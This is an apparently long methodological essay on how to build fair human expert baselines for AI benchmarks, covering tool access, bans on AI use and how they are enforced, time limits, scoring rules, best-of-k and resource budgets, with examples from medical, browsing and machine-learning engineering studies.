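The doctors typed their questions into a chat window connected to the same Gatekeeper, so they had essentially the same interface as the models. They could take as long and order as many tests as they wanted. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists, with a median of 12 years' experience. They worked on the 56 most recent cases and correctly diagnosed 19.9% of those they attempted. The best doctor reached 41%. On all 304 cases, OpenAI's o3 scored 78.6%, and a Microsoft scaffold that makes a model play a panel of five doctors reached 85.5% in its most accurate version. The different sets of cases don't explain the gap, since the AI systems tended to do better on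 the recent 56 than on the full set.

The doctors could not use search engines, language models or any other online source of medical information. Nori and colleagues wanted to stop them from finding the published cases, and to measure the doctors' own ability rather than that of AI summaries in search results. The models apparently had nothing to consult but the Gatekeeper either, but only the doctors lost a resource they normally rely on. A family doctor who suspects a rare infection would look up its symptoms before ordering an expensive test, whereas o3 was trained on a great deal of medical literature. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that doctors can normally consult search engines, textbooks, colleagues and clinical guidelines, and that generalists might refer such complex cases to specialists.

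*Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough idea of how much the ban hurt the doctors' performance. The study gave 20 clinicians 302 cases from the same journal series. Two clinicians read each case report and listed possible diagnoses without help. One then revised their list using search engines and standard medical resources, while the other could also use AMIE, Google's diagnostic model. The clinicians without AMIE most often used UpToDate, a clinical reference work (34% of cases), Google (30%) and PubMed, a database of medical papers (22%).

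Before any help, 33.6% of the lists included the correct diagnosis, and 15.9% ranked it first. After search, 44.5% included it and 24.3% ranked it first. The figures from before any help cover both groups of clinicians, and the group with search had started slightly ahead, so the difference slightly overstates the benefit. Within that group, 37 lists gained the correct diagnosis after search and 12 lost it, a net gain of 25 cases out of 302, or about eight percentage points. Some of that gain may come from the second look at the case rather than the search. The clinicians would have gained far more if they had simply been finding the published cases.

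A similar gain would raise the doctors' accuracy in the Microsoft study from 20% to about 30%. This estimate is rough because McDuff and colleagues presented each case as a complete report, while Nori and colleagues made the doctors ask for every finding. Still, o3's lead is much too large for the search ban to explain most of it. The ban matters more for Nori and colleagues' headline claim that one version of their system, at 80%, was four times as accurate as the doctors. If the doctors had scored 30%, it would have been less than three times as accurate. Testing generalists on cases that would normally go to specialists may have lowered the doctors' scores more than the lack of a search engine did, though no experiment here separates the two effects.

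In McDuff and colleagues' own comparison, the clinicians instead had the advantage of seeing the images and tables in the case reports, while AMIE got only the main text. AMIE still listed the correct diagnosis in 59.1% of cases, more than the clinicians did with search. That score also comes from an older generation of models.

Researchers can keep doctors from looking up the answers without banning search. They can use unpublished cases, or block the journal's website and check the doctors' browsing records afterwards. Both options take more work than a ban, but they would let the doctors keep using UpToDate.

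### Identical or customary tools

Cowley and colleagues argue that researchers should match the human and machine tests as closely as possible, down to the individual items each side completes. If both sides have identical tools, neither can win because it has a better search engine or a journal subscription. Another laboratory can also rebuild the set-up a year later to test new people or models, whereas the web and the experts' own software will have changed by then.

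The objection to giving experts and models identical tools is that part of an expert's skill lies in knowing her own. A biologist who has used the yeast database every week for ten years knows which of its fields are reliable and which are usually empty. She can't use that knowledge if she has to work from ten search snippets. *ABC-Bench* found that a coding format held experts back in a similar way. Cowley and colleagues also ask researchers to account for the strengths and weaknesses of both experts and models, so their own principles don't always favour identical tools.

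An unsuitable interface can hold back a model too, as ARC Prize's standard scaffold did, but researchers often overlook this. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) points out that they readily accept that a model may score well without having the underlying ability, but are much less willing to consider that it may have the ability and still score poorly. AGORA's minimal scaffold and ChemBench's text strings may also have held models back.

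*A comparative biology approach to DNN modeling of vision* summarises the psychologist Chaz Firestone's proposals for fair comparisons between humans and machines as limiting machines like humans, limiting humans like machines, and adapting tasks to the "species" that performs them. The first two lead towards giving both sides an identical interface, while the third leads towards letting each side use what suits it.

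Letting experts use their customary tools also causes problems. Experts use different tools, so one biologist may score higher than another only because her university pays for more journals. The software may also do part of the work. Some versions of ChemDraw can predict an NMR spectrum, and a chemist who uses that function on a question about NMR signals is reporting the program's answer. Chemists do work this way, so it belongs in a measure of professional performance, but it reveals little about the chemist's own reasoning. If the chemist beats an agent that doesn't have ChemDraw, it is unclear whether the chemist or the program made the difference.

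The choice of tools for the experts doesn't always affect whether the agent beats them. Suppose yeast biologists score 40% with the agent's search tool and 60% with their own tools. An agent that scores 30% loses and one that scores 70% wins, whichever tools the biologists use. An agent that scores 50% beats biologists who have only its search tool but loses to those using their own tools, so a report that gives only one of these comparisons is misleading.

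Researchers who can run only one condition should therefore choose the one that makes their claim harder to support. If they want to show that an agent outperforms experts, the experts should have their usual tools. If they want to show that experts are still ahead, the agent should have the best scaffold available. The doctors' low score in the Microsoft study would have been stronger evidence if they had been able to search. The annotators' win in AGORA is more convincing because they had no Python, but the agents' basic scaffold weakens it.

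The right level also depends on what the baseline is for. Identical tools suit research into how people and models reason or search with the same information, and tasks for which experts have no established software. A matched environment is best for a closed archive, such as a company's internal files, because the documents are fixed and experts can quickly get used to an ordinary editor. For claims about a profession, or about replacing people in a job, experts need their customary tools, and the agent should have whatever tools its users would give it. Safety thresholds require particular care with the agent's setup, because a poor scaffold could make a dangerous model score below the threshold.

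Researchers can also combine the levels. They might fix the resources that are easy to count and leave the rest open, much as *TasteVal* gave experts and AI systems the same computing budget, time and coding model. With enough experts, they can randomly assign half to the agent's interface and half to their own tools. The difference between the two groups shows how much the interface hinders experts, which is now mostly guesswork. Experts' own tools increasingly include AI, which raises separate problems. *Workspace-Bench 1.0* (2026), for example, let its 20 experts use agents as assistants.

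McCaslin and colleagues recommend that safety reports describe the experts' qualifications, the resources they had, such as internet access, biological design tools or nothing at all, and any important differences between their test and the AI's. For a mixed design like ChemBench's, reports should state for each question whether the experts could look things up.

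## Whether the experts may use AI

Most baselines that allow web search forbid AI assistants. If a biologist copies her answer from Claude, her score partly reflects Claude's ability, so comparing her score with Claude's partly compares Claude with itself.

Banning AI has a drawback, because many professionals now work with it. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) recruited 161 teachers, career coaches, therapists, human-resources staff and people in similar jobs, and most reported using language models regularly or occasionally. In *If You Had to Pitch Your Ideal Software* (2025), 26 of 30 experts in user-experience design reported at least a year of experience with AI. A ban deprives such people of a tool they normally use, and they may be out of practice at working without it. Their scores then represent a kind of expert who is becoming unusual, and probably understate what an employer would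 get from them.

### Wording a ban

*SATA-BENCH* (Xu, Cui et al., 2025) tested models on 1,604 multiple-choice questions that each have several correct answers. The human baseline came from non-experts on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The researchers allowed these workers to consult Google, Wikipedia, journals and textbooks, but not to ask other people or use AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Workers had to spend at least two minutes on each question, and the researchers added decoy options to catch people who weren't paying attention. They discarded the 7.1% of submissions in which the worker chose a decoy, took less than a minute or broke the rules on looking things up.

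The decoys and the minimum time catch carelessness, not AI use. A worker who asks a chatbot will probably avoid the decoys and can wait out the two minutes. The scores are better evidence that most workers obeyed the rule against using AI. Workers picked exactly the right set of options on 17.9% of questions, while Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from early 2024, did so on 35.6%. Workers who routinely copied a chatbot's answers would have scored closer to the chatbot.

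The three annotators who checked the answer key were also barred from using AI, but Xu, Cui and colleagues showed them anonymous answers from four models alongside the original answer. The instructions advised them to solve each question before looking at these answers. An unsure annotator may still choose an answer that all four models gave, which would bias the key towards the models' answers and lower the human score.

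The term "AI" also needs a definition. *AwarenessBench* (2026) forbids AI tools, including search engines, yet it allows translation software, much of which relies on AI. *Seek-and-Solve* (2026), which tests reasoning about photographs, prohibits language models and reverse image search. Its participants could use a text search to recall a fact, such as the location of a landmark they had recognised, but not to solve the problem directly. That rule is sensible, but each participant has to judge whether a search counts as recalling a fact or solving the problem. A list of forbidden functions would be clearer. For example, the yeast biologists could be allowed spelling and translation tools, but nothing that answers questions, summarises papers or suggests search terms.

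### AI summaries in search results

A biologist can accidentally break a ban on AI by searching Google, which often puts an AI-written summary, called an AI Overview, above its results. Pew Research Center found these summaries on 18% of the searches it studied from March 2025. The share rose from 8% for searches of one or two words to 53% for searches of ten words or more. Search Engine Roundtable's *Almost Half Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews & Climbing* (2026) reports that two analytics firms put the overall share at about 43% and 48% by July 2026, with a higher share for searches seeking information.

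Someone who pastes a whole benchmark question into Google is therefore quite likely to see a model's attempt at an answer. She can't unsee it, and Google offers no way to switch off its AI summaries, as Tangermann (2026) complains in *It's Awful That Google Won't Just Let Users Turn Off AI Overviews*. An instruction that allows Google but forbids AI also means something different now than it did in 2022, so baselines that used the same instruction in different years may not be comparable.

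Researchers can block AI summaries. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) compared novices who had AI and the internet with novices who had only the internet. Participants worked in a laboratory for up to eight weeks on laptops and phones that the study provided. For the internet-only group, firewalls on the network and the devices blocked AI summaries and every other AI tool the researchers knew of. Participants could read discussion forums but could not post in them or use email or messaging apps.

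This is the strictest enforcement among these studies, but it would be hard to impose on busy specialists, who would have to travel to a laboratory and work without their own computers, software and subscriptions. An easier option is to give baseliners a search engine without AI summaries, which prevents accidental exposure to AI but doesn't stop anyone from opening a chatbot.

### Checking that experts comply

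Most researchers rely on promises, monitoring or signs of AI in the answers to enforce a ban on AI. *ABC-Bench* asked baseliners whether they had used AI and had those hired through Upwork turn on screen capture. A screen recording shows a chatbot open in a browser tab, but not one on a phone. Many people also dislike being recorded. *If You Had to Pitch Your Ideal Software* offered participants an extra $5 for a screen recording, and only eleven sent one. The researchers had made participants confirm that they understood the ban and had threatened to reject and report anyone who broke it. They still had to replace eight submissions, five of them from experts, because of low quality or the use of outside AI.

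Another common measure is to disable copying and pasting. This makes it less convenient to give a chatbot a long question, but hardly matters for a short one that the biologist can retype in ten seconds. It also interferes with legitimate work, such as pasting a gene name into a database's search form.

Researchers can also compare submissions with model outputs. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveyed researchers who had collected free-text answers online. Of the 44 who had noticed AI-written responses, 29.5% cited a close resemblance to known model output and 31.8% cited high similarity between different workers' answers. Such signs are useful for essays but nearly useless for short answers. The biologist and the model may both answer 18% because it is correct. A shared wrong answer, such as 31%, is more suspicious, but both may have taken it from the same misleading experiment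 in the paper. The method also misses a biologist who asks a chatbot which paper to read and then reads the chart herself. If researchers discard every submission that matches a model's, they will mostly discard correct ones and lower the baseline.

### How often paid participants use AI anyway

The best recent evidence on how often participants use AI comes from ordinary online studies, not expert baselines. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 workers on Prolific, a site that recruits research participants, to 712,930 submissions made between December 2022 and February 2026. ChatGPT had contributed to only 1% of the submissions, although 68% of the workers had used it at least once. The most frequent 5% of users accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions.

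Some studies allowed this use of AI, but Sehgal and colleagues usually couldn't tell which. In 60 submissions that had reached a payment decision, the worker's exchange with ChatGPT showed that the study banned AI. The researchers running those studies paid for all 60. About half of all assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, which Prolific's AI detector doesn't check.

Other studies found higher rates. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* examined the keystrokes of 928 Prolific participants in mid-2025. About 9% submitted text that they apparently had not typed themselves, despite measures to deter them. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 people about drones and privacy. They suspected AI use in fewer than 10% of responses on Prolific but more than 80% on Mechanical Turk. None of the 50 Prolific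 participants asked to avoid AI appeared to use it, but AI use on Prolific was already so rare that this could be chance. Disabling copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced AI use but also lowered answer quality.

These rates may not apply to expert baselines. Sehgal and colleagues found more AI use in longer and better-paid studies, and expert baselines are usually both. Sehgal and colleagues also excluded submissions that took more than two hours, as many agent tasks do, and didn't count the use of chatbots other than ChatGPT. But specialists whom the researchers know by name may be less likely to use AI, because they have a reputation to lose.

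Even a little cheating can raise scores enough to matter. In the keystroke study, the suspected cheaters outperformed the others by up to 1.5 standard deviations, enough to put an average participant ahead of about 93% of the group. Suppose 18 yeast biologists average 45% on their own and two others secretly use a model that scores 75%. The average of all 20 rises only to 48%, but the best score is now 75%, which is the model's score. Small groups are more vulnerable, since one cheater among three biologists would raise the average to 55%.

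### AppSci-Bench: experts with a coding assistant

*AppSci-Bench* gave its baseliners an AI assistant, so it did not have to enforce a ban on AI. Each of its seven tasks is to build an AI agent for a business, such as one that checks supplier invoices against contracts. A language model plays the client, who starts with a vague request and reveals details only when asked. The two people assigned to each task had roughly four hours, during which they could question the client, explore the company's development systems and use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with Claude Opus 4.8. They could not see the benchmark's code.

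The agent in the comparison also ran Opus 4.8, but in the benchmark's own scaffold. Its scores below are averages over three successful attempts, and all scores are out of 100.

| What the solver had to build | Weaker human attempt | Stronger human attempt | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice checker | 99 | 99 | 72 |
| Customer-call recorder | 45 | 74 | 64 |
| Policy-violation finder | 43 | 66 | 35 |
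| Slide maker | 43 | 64 | 70 |
| Airline service agent | 56 | 68 | 61 |
| Customer-database assistant | 51 | 70 | 65 |
| Bank service agent | 9 | 21 | 9 |
| Average | 49 | 66 | 54 |

The agent beat the stronger human attempt only on the slide maker. It beat the weaker attempt on four tasks, lost to it on two, and tied with it on the bank service agent. With only two attempts per task, the difference between the weaker and stronger attempts may be due to luck as much as skill.

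Because both sides had Opus 4.8, the participants' lead can't come from a better model. Part of it probably comes from talking to the client. The participants uncovered 83% of the client's requirements on average, compared with 59% for Opus 4.8 working alone. They kept asking questions throughout the work, while the agent tended to ask first and then build.

The people may also have benefited from a better scaffold. When both scaffolds ran a newer model, Opus 5, with the same instructions and stricter scoring, Claude Code reached 59.1% and the benchmark's scaffold 44.7%. Isolating what the people contributed would require comparing their scores with those of Opus 4.8 running alone in Claude Code. The human and agent scores are also correlated across tasks, at about 0.81. Some tasks are presumably harder for everyone, but the shared model could also have caused similar failures on both sides.

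### Allowed to use AI, but not to rely on it

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) let participants use the web and AI tools to search for information, but told them not to rely exclusively on AI. This rule falls between a ban and full permission. They studied whether people and AI make different mistakes, so that combining them could beat either alone. Their 1,886 questions cover specialist knowledge, fact-finding, long texts and spotting deceptive AI behaviour. The 424 participants were experienced fact checkers from Prolific, not specialists in each subject.

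Individual participants answered 43.5% of the test questions correctly even though they were allowed to use AI, while GPT-5-mini, a small model, got 68.9%. These figures exclude one set of questions that was too easy for the model. Participants spent about three minutes per question, and the researchers had disabled copy and paste, which made it awkward to give a chatbot a long text.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues call this condition "unassisted", meaning that their study supplied no help. Some participants may have used AI often and others never, so the 43.5% may combine people who used only search with people who also used AI. It is also hard to check whether someone relied "exclusively" on AI. A log of each participant's AI use would have let the researchers separate the two groups.

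A further experiment shows how much an assisted score can depend on the assistant. New participants saw GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, with explanations, for the questions it was least confident about. Accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. Most of the gain came from questions the model got right. The improvement on questions it got wrong was not statistically significant, so people mainly adopted its correct answers and seldom caught its mistakes.

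Results also depend on the form of the help. When the model split each question into parts and people answered the parts where its confidence was low, accuracy on the fact-finding questions rose from 31.7% to 49.2%. On the questions about deception, the same method produced no correct answers. "Expert with AI" covers many conditions, so a report needs to describe which assistant the experts had and what it did for them.

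### What the three baselines estimate

| Baseline | What it estimates | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Expert alone | What experts remember and can work out | Does the model know more than an expert? |
| Expert with search | How well experts find and judge information without a model | Is the agent better at research than a person? |
| Expert with search and AI | How well experts work with one particular assistant | Does an expert still add anything to the agent? |

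An AI-assisted baseline is hard to interpret unless the report also gives the AI's score without the experts. Suppose yeast biologists score 10% alone, 45% with search, and 70% with search and the agent's help, while the agent scores 62% by itself. The agent does better than biologists who only search, but a laboratory that already uses it would still lose eight points by removing the biologists. If the assisted biologists had scored 60%, their involvement would have made the agent's answers slightly worse.

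In *SciΠvot* (2026), thirteen doctoral students and postdocs chose between two plans for a research project and could ask an AI assistant to explain the project's records and how the plans differed. The participants made the final choice and were right in 182 of 248 cases (73.4%), compared with about 50% for guessing. They could choose among several assistants, so the score reflects a mixture of models as well as the participants' own judgement.

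Researchers can also allow AI for one part of the work and forbid it for the rest. In *TasteVal*, the experts and the AI systems used the same coding model, Opus 4.8, to carry out experiments, but the experts could not use AI to design the experiments or interpret the results. The comparison therefore mostly measures scientific judgement. This approach works well when the parts of the task are easy to separate, but a partial ban on AI is as hard to enforce as any other.

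### Very long tasks

Benchmark makers usually show that a task is solvable by having a person complete it without AI. Some people argue that this will become impractical as agents take on longer work, and that only people working with AI will be able to show that such tasks are solvable. A task that takes an expert three months requires about 500 hours. At $119 an hour, the rate *TasteVal* used to calculate its experts' cost, one attempt would cost almost $60,000, and two attempts at each of 50 such tasks would cost about $6 million. An expert with a strong AI assistant might finish in much less time.

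The argument is sound about cost, but there are other ways to show that a task can be done besides having AI-assisted people do it. A task taken from a finished project comes with evidence that someone has already done it. An agent's success is also enough if the grader can check the result reliably, as when a computer verifies a mathematical proof.

The main objection to AI-assisted baselines is that they change with every model release. The participants in *AppSci-Bench* worked with Opus 4.8 and might have scored higher with the stronger Opus 5, which the benchmark also tested. This is a serious problem when the baseline serves as a reference level, because an agent might beat last year's assisted experts only because their assistant was worse. The experts' results can still show that a task is solvable.

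Researchers can limit the problem by naming the exact model the experts used and treating the baseline as a record of one date. *TasteVal* similarly gives its expert baseline the release date of Opus 4.8 when it plots progress over time. Keeping the baseline current is harder, because the experts have to repeat the work with each new assistant. In *TasteVal*, an attempt cost an average of $9,123 for an expert and $282 for the best model, so researchers can afford to retest models far more often than people.

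## Time limits, pay and number of attempts

Looking things up takes time, so an open-book score depends on when the expert stops. A biologist answering a question about a yeast experiment from memory gains little from an extra hour. With a search engine, she might find nothing in the first ten minutes, the right paper after thirty, and the figure she needs after forty. She would then fail under a 30-minute limit but succeed under a one-hour limit.

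Most researchers cap the time a baseliner can spend. Some also set a minimum, because people who find a question tedious may give up long before they run out of ideas. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a benchmark of 335 web-search questions that depend on events of the preceding 90 days, required its baseliners to search for at least two hours before giving up on a question. They solved 31% of these questions and 30% of a set from BrowseComp, an older OpenAI benchmark of hard-to-find facts.

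LiveBrowseComp gave every candidate question to three people and discarded it if any of them solved it within 30 minutes. With a 30-minute cap, the human score would therefore have been close to zero. The choice of time limit could have moved the human baseline by about 30 points, with the same people, tools and questions.

### K-BrowseComp: half an hour per question

In *K-BROWSECOMP*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) gave people a short time limit on difficult questions about Korea. One question asks for a song that is the fourth track on a 2025 album, has a five-character title, and contains the Korean for "it's okay" seven times. People wrote 300 of the benchmark's 400 questions. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the other 100, and Lee and colleagues kept only those that two smaller models had failed.

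For the human baseline, Lee and colleagues drew 60 questions at random, 30 from each part, and divided them among four native Korean speakers. Each question got one attempt by one person, who had 30 minutes and could use any ordinary search engine but no language model. They compared the results with the answers GPT-5.5 had already given to the same questions.

| | Four Korean speakers | GPT-5.5 |
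|---|---|---|
| Correct, questions written by people | 1 of 30 | 15 of 30 |
| Correct, questions written by Claude | 8 of 30 | 11 of 30 |
| Correct, all questions | 9 of 60 (15%) | 26 of 60 (43%) |
| Wrong | 7 | 24 |
| No answer | 44 | 10 |

The people did better on Claude's questions than on those written by other people, while GPT-5.5 did worse. That fits how Lee and colleagues chose Claude's questions, since a question that two models get wrong isn't necessarily hard for a person. With only four people and 30 questions in each part, the exact sizes of these differences are unreliable.

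The 44 blank answers matter more. Lee and colleagues scored them as zero, so GPT-5.5 won by 26 to 9. Counting only the questions each side answered, the people would have scored 56% (9 of 16) and GPT-5.5 52% (26 of 50). If each wrong answer had lost a point, both sides would have finished with two points.

The best scoring rule depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. A blank is as useless as a mistake to someone who just needs the answer, so for them the score out of 60 is the right one. Deducting points for wrong answers makes sense if people would act on them without checking. Accuracy on answered questions is a poor main figure, because a solver can raise it by skipping everything difficult. Researchers can let readers choose by publishing the number of correct, wrong and blank answers, as Lee and colleagues did.

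People and models can also leave blanks for different reasons. All 44 human blanks came from people who had used the full half hour, whereas GPT-5.5 left blanks when it explicitly declined to answer. Other benchmarks make declining harder. On *LiveBrowseComp*, for example, the scaffold prompts a model that reaches its limit to give a final answer based on what it has found. Asking baseliners for their best guess when time runs out would treat people and models alike. A biologist who had narrowed the yeast question down to two papers could then guess between them and would be right about half the time.

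### A capped score is a lower bound

If the four Korean speakers had continued, they would presumably have kept their nine correct answers and filled in some of the 44 blanks correctly. Their 15% is therefore a lower bound on what the same people could do with more time. If they had filled in every blank correctly and left their seven mistakes unchanged, they would have scored 53 out of 60, or 88%. Their score with more time would probably be far below that, but the results don't show how far. Lee and colleagues caution that they did not measure what people can do with unrestricted time, collaboration or specialised tools.

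More time can occasionally make experts' answers worse. In McDuff and colleagues' medical study, some clinicians dropped the correct diagnosis after searching, though more of them added it. People also get tired. But these effects are minor on questions where most failures are unanswered questions rather than wrong answers.

Researchers can find out how much the time limit matters by recording when each correct answer arrived. Suppose yeast biologists have solved 20% of the questions after 10 minutes, 40% after 20 and 45% after 30. Their progress is slowing, so a longer limit would probably add only a few points. If they have instead solved 10%, 25% and 45% at those times, the limit stopped them while they were still making steady progress, and the 45% mostly reflects the researchers' choice of limit.

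The same holds for agents in tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reported in its *More compute, more capability*. An agent's equivalent of working time is the number of tokens it uses, each about three-quarters of a word long. On about 8% of AISI's cybersecurity tasks, agents succeeded only when allowed at least 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model's performance levelled off within its usual token limit. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work.

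### EvoBrowseComp: two hours, with feedback

*EvoBrowseComp* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) allowed up to two hours per question, four times as long as the Korean study. An automated system wrote the 800 questions, half in English and half in Chinese, drawing on events since January 2026. Six evaluators, all with at least a master's degree and a background in language technology, each tried 100 questions. They could use a web browser but no AI assistant. They solved 24% of the English questions and 20% of the Chinese ones, or 22% overall. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 46.2% in English and 38.3% in Chinese on the full set.

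The difference between 15% and 22% does not measure the value of an extra hour and a half, because the two studies used different questions, different people and different rules for wrong answers. A wrong answer was final in the Korean study. In Wang and colleagues' study, two people judged the answers, and an evaluator whose answer was wrong kept working until she found the right one or the two hours ran out.

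This feedback helps a lot on questions with a few plausible answers. A biologist who can't decide between 31% and 18% on the yeast question can submit 31%, learn that it is wrong, and submit 18%. The models submitted one answer per run and got no such feedback. The evaluators' 22% may therefore overstate what they would have scored with a single submission, though it is a lower bound on what they could have scored with more time. Neither correction is likely to close the gap of about 20 points, but their sizes are unknown.

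Long time limits also make the work gruelling. An evaluator who failed 78 of 100 questions spent 156 hours on unsuccessful searches, about four working weeks. She may not search as hard on the ninetieth question as on the first. Giving more people fewer questions each would reduce this problem.

### RE-Bench and best-of-k

A longer time limit can change whether experts or agents are ahead, as *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024) shows. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, gave both sides seven open-ended problems in machine-learning engineering, such as making a program run faster on a graphics chip. The 61 experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. Experts and agents got the same starting solution, the same kind of hardware and a way to score their progress as they worked.

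With a total of two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. The experts were narrowly ahead with eight hours and scored twice as high as the best agent with 32 hours. The agents, which ran o1-preview or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could produce and test solutions more than ten times as fast as the experts, but they gained less from additional time.

Wijk and colleagues counted the 32 hours across several separate attempts and took the best result, so no expert worked for 32 hours. This method is called best-of-k, where k is the number of attempts. Four experts who each work for eight hours use 32 hours in total, as does an agent that makes 16 two-hour attempts. Best-of-k therefore allows a fair comparison on the same total time even if experts and agents work best in stretches of different lengths. For example, an agent that gets stuck after two hours does better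 by starting again than by continuing.

The method favours solvers whose results vary a lot. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then at least one of *k* attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. An agent that succeeds one time in ten would reach 81% with 16 attempts. In practice, a model tends to fail on the same problems each time, so the gain is smaller. The figures in *LiveBrowseComp* imply that MiniMax M2.5 answered 60% of BrowseComp's questions correctly in an average run, and 73% in at least one of four runs.

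Best-of-k reports only the best attempt, or the most successful person in a group, so it hides the typical result. Most of the agents' solutions in RE-Bench scored close to zero, but a few were very good. Using best-of-k also requires a way to recognise the best attempt. The engineers and agents could measure how fast their programs ran, but 16 attempts at the yeast question might produce five different percentages with no way to choose among them. Four experts who start separately also can't build on one another's work, so their best result may understate what one of them would achieve in four consecutive days.

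### Long tasks since 2024

Agents have become much better at long tasks since RE-Bench. METR now tracks this with the 50% time horizon, which *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, in expert working time, at which an agent should succeed half the time. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) puts Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours on software tasks, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR (2026) reports in a note on its methods that the same model scored highly on the RE-Bench problems, apparently without cheating.

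*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November 2026, newer models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models could finish was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The finding that experts lead at eight hours is therefore out of date, at least for work that a program can check. Models did worse on tasks that depend on judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR had models design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

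In the METR update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. Time limits on human participants add to the difficulty. METR's original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), gave participants at most eight hours per task. As of January 2026, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest (METR, 2026).

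METR also calculates a task's length from successful human attempts only, so a time cap can make people look faster than they are, as well as less able. Suppose three engineers finish a task in two, three and four hours, and two others run out of time after eight. The successful attempts average three hours, but without the cap all five would have averaged more than five hours, because the two who ran out of time needed more than eight. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, took failed attempts into account and got time horizons 28% to 47% longer.

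### Hours, searches, tokens and money

People and agents use different resources, so there is no neutral way to give them the same budget. AISI notes that evaluators can cap an agent's steps, tokens, running time or spending. For people, evaluators usually cap time. In the Korean study, the people had 30 minutes and unlimited searches, while GPT-5.5 had ten searches and no comparable time limit.

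An invented example shows how much the choice can matter. A biologist who earns $100 an hour spends half an hour on each yeast question and answers 45% correctly. She makes ten searches per question and reads about 7,500 words, or 10,000 tokens. An agent makes ten searches a minute and costs $1 a minute.

| What each side may use per question | Biologist | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Half an hour | 45% | 65%, after 300 searches |
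| $50 | 45% | 66%, after 50 minutes |
| Ten searches | 45% | 30%, after one minute |
| 10,000 tokens of reading | 45% | 5%, after opening one paper |

The agent is ahead if both sides get the same time or money, and the biologist is ahead if they get the same number of searches or amount of reading. Every row is correct, but a laboratory deciding whom to give the work to should look at time and money. Someone studying how well people and agents choose their searches will learn more from the row for searches. The row for reading is hardly useful for any purpose, because the biologist skims and an agent reads a whole page even when it doesn't need to.

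A cap on steps can even change how one model's reasoning settings rank. Wang and colleagues limited agents to 40 tool calls per question. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 34.5% on the English questions at its "high" reasoning setting but only 16.5% at "max", which should be better. It exceeded the limit on 75.5% of the questions at "max", compared with 38.8% at "high". The lower score shows that the model searched too long for this limit, and is weak evidence of how many answers it could have found without one.

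The effect of a search limit varies between models. When Lee and colleagues doubled the limit from 10 to 20 for two models weaker than GPT-5.5, the models' scores changed by −1 and +4 percentage points. GPT-5.5 used an average of 9.2 of its 10 searches on questions it got wrong and 7.1 on those it got right, so it may have run out of searches on some of the questions it missed.

AISI found that agents need more tokens for tasks that take skilled people longer, so under a fixed limit they run out first on the longest tasks. An expert would take about 20 hours to break into one simulated computer network, and no model succeeded with fewer than 30 million tokens. Raising the limit on AISI's smaller cybersecurity tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened one recent model's 80% time horizon (the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time) from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.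 An agent that loses to experts under a small token limit might beat them under a larger one.

The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of how hard it is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were about as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes, but difficulty rose steadily beyond that. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore a much smaller achievement for a model than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

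Cost is the easiest measure to apply to both experts and agents, and agents are usually far cheaper. In *TasteVal*, one expert attempt costs as much as 32 attempts by the best model. But the price of a given model can fall within months, so a ranking at equal cost should include the date of the prices used. A report that gives the time, searches, tokens and cost for both experts and agents lets readers make whichever comparison they need.

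### Pay, practice and feedback

How researchers pay baseliners affects how long the baseliners keep searching. The simplest option is a flat fee per question or task. *ABC-Bench*, for example, allowed five hours and paid $200 per task. A flat fee is easy to budget for, but it rewards people for stopping early. At $50 per question, a biologist who gives up after ten minutes earns $300 an hour, while one who searches for two hours earns $25 an hour.

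A bonus for correct answers weakens the incentive to give up early but doesn't remove it. Suppose an expert has found nothing after half an hour and thinks another 90 minutes would give her a one-in-five chance of success. A $100 bonus is then worth an expected $20, which is low pay for that much time. A minimum time is therefore useful on very hard questions even when there is a bonus. Hourly pay also removes the incentive to give up early, but it gives experts a reason to work slowly, which seriously distorts measurements of speed but has little effect on measurements of accuracy.

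METR paid bonuses for speed or success to the people it timed, which suits a study that measures how long tasks take. For an accuracy baseline, a speed bonus would be a mistake, since the easiest way to save time is to skip the final check. Bonuses for correct answers also have drawbacks, because they encourage guessing unless wrong answers are penalized, and they make it more tempting to consult a forbidden chatbot.

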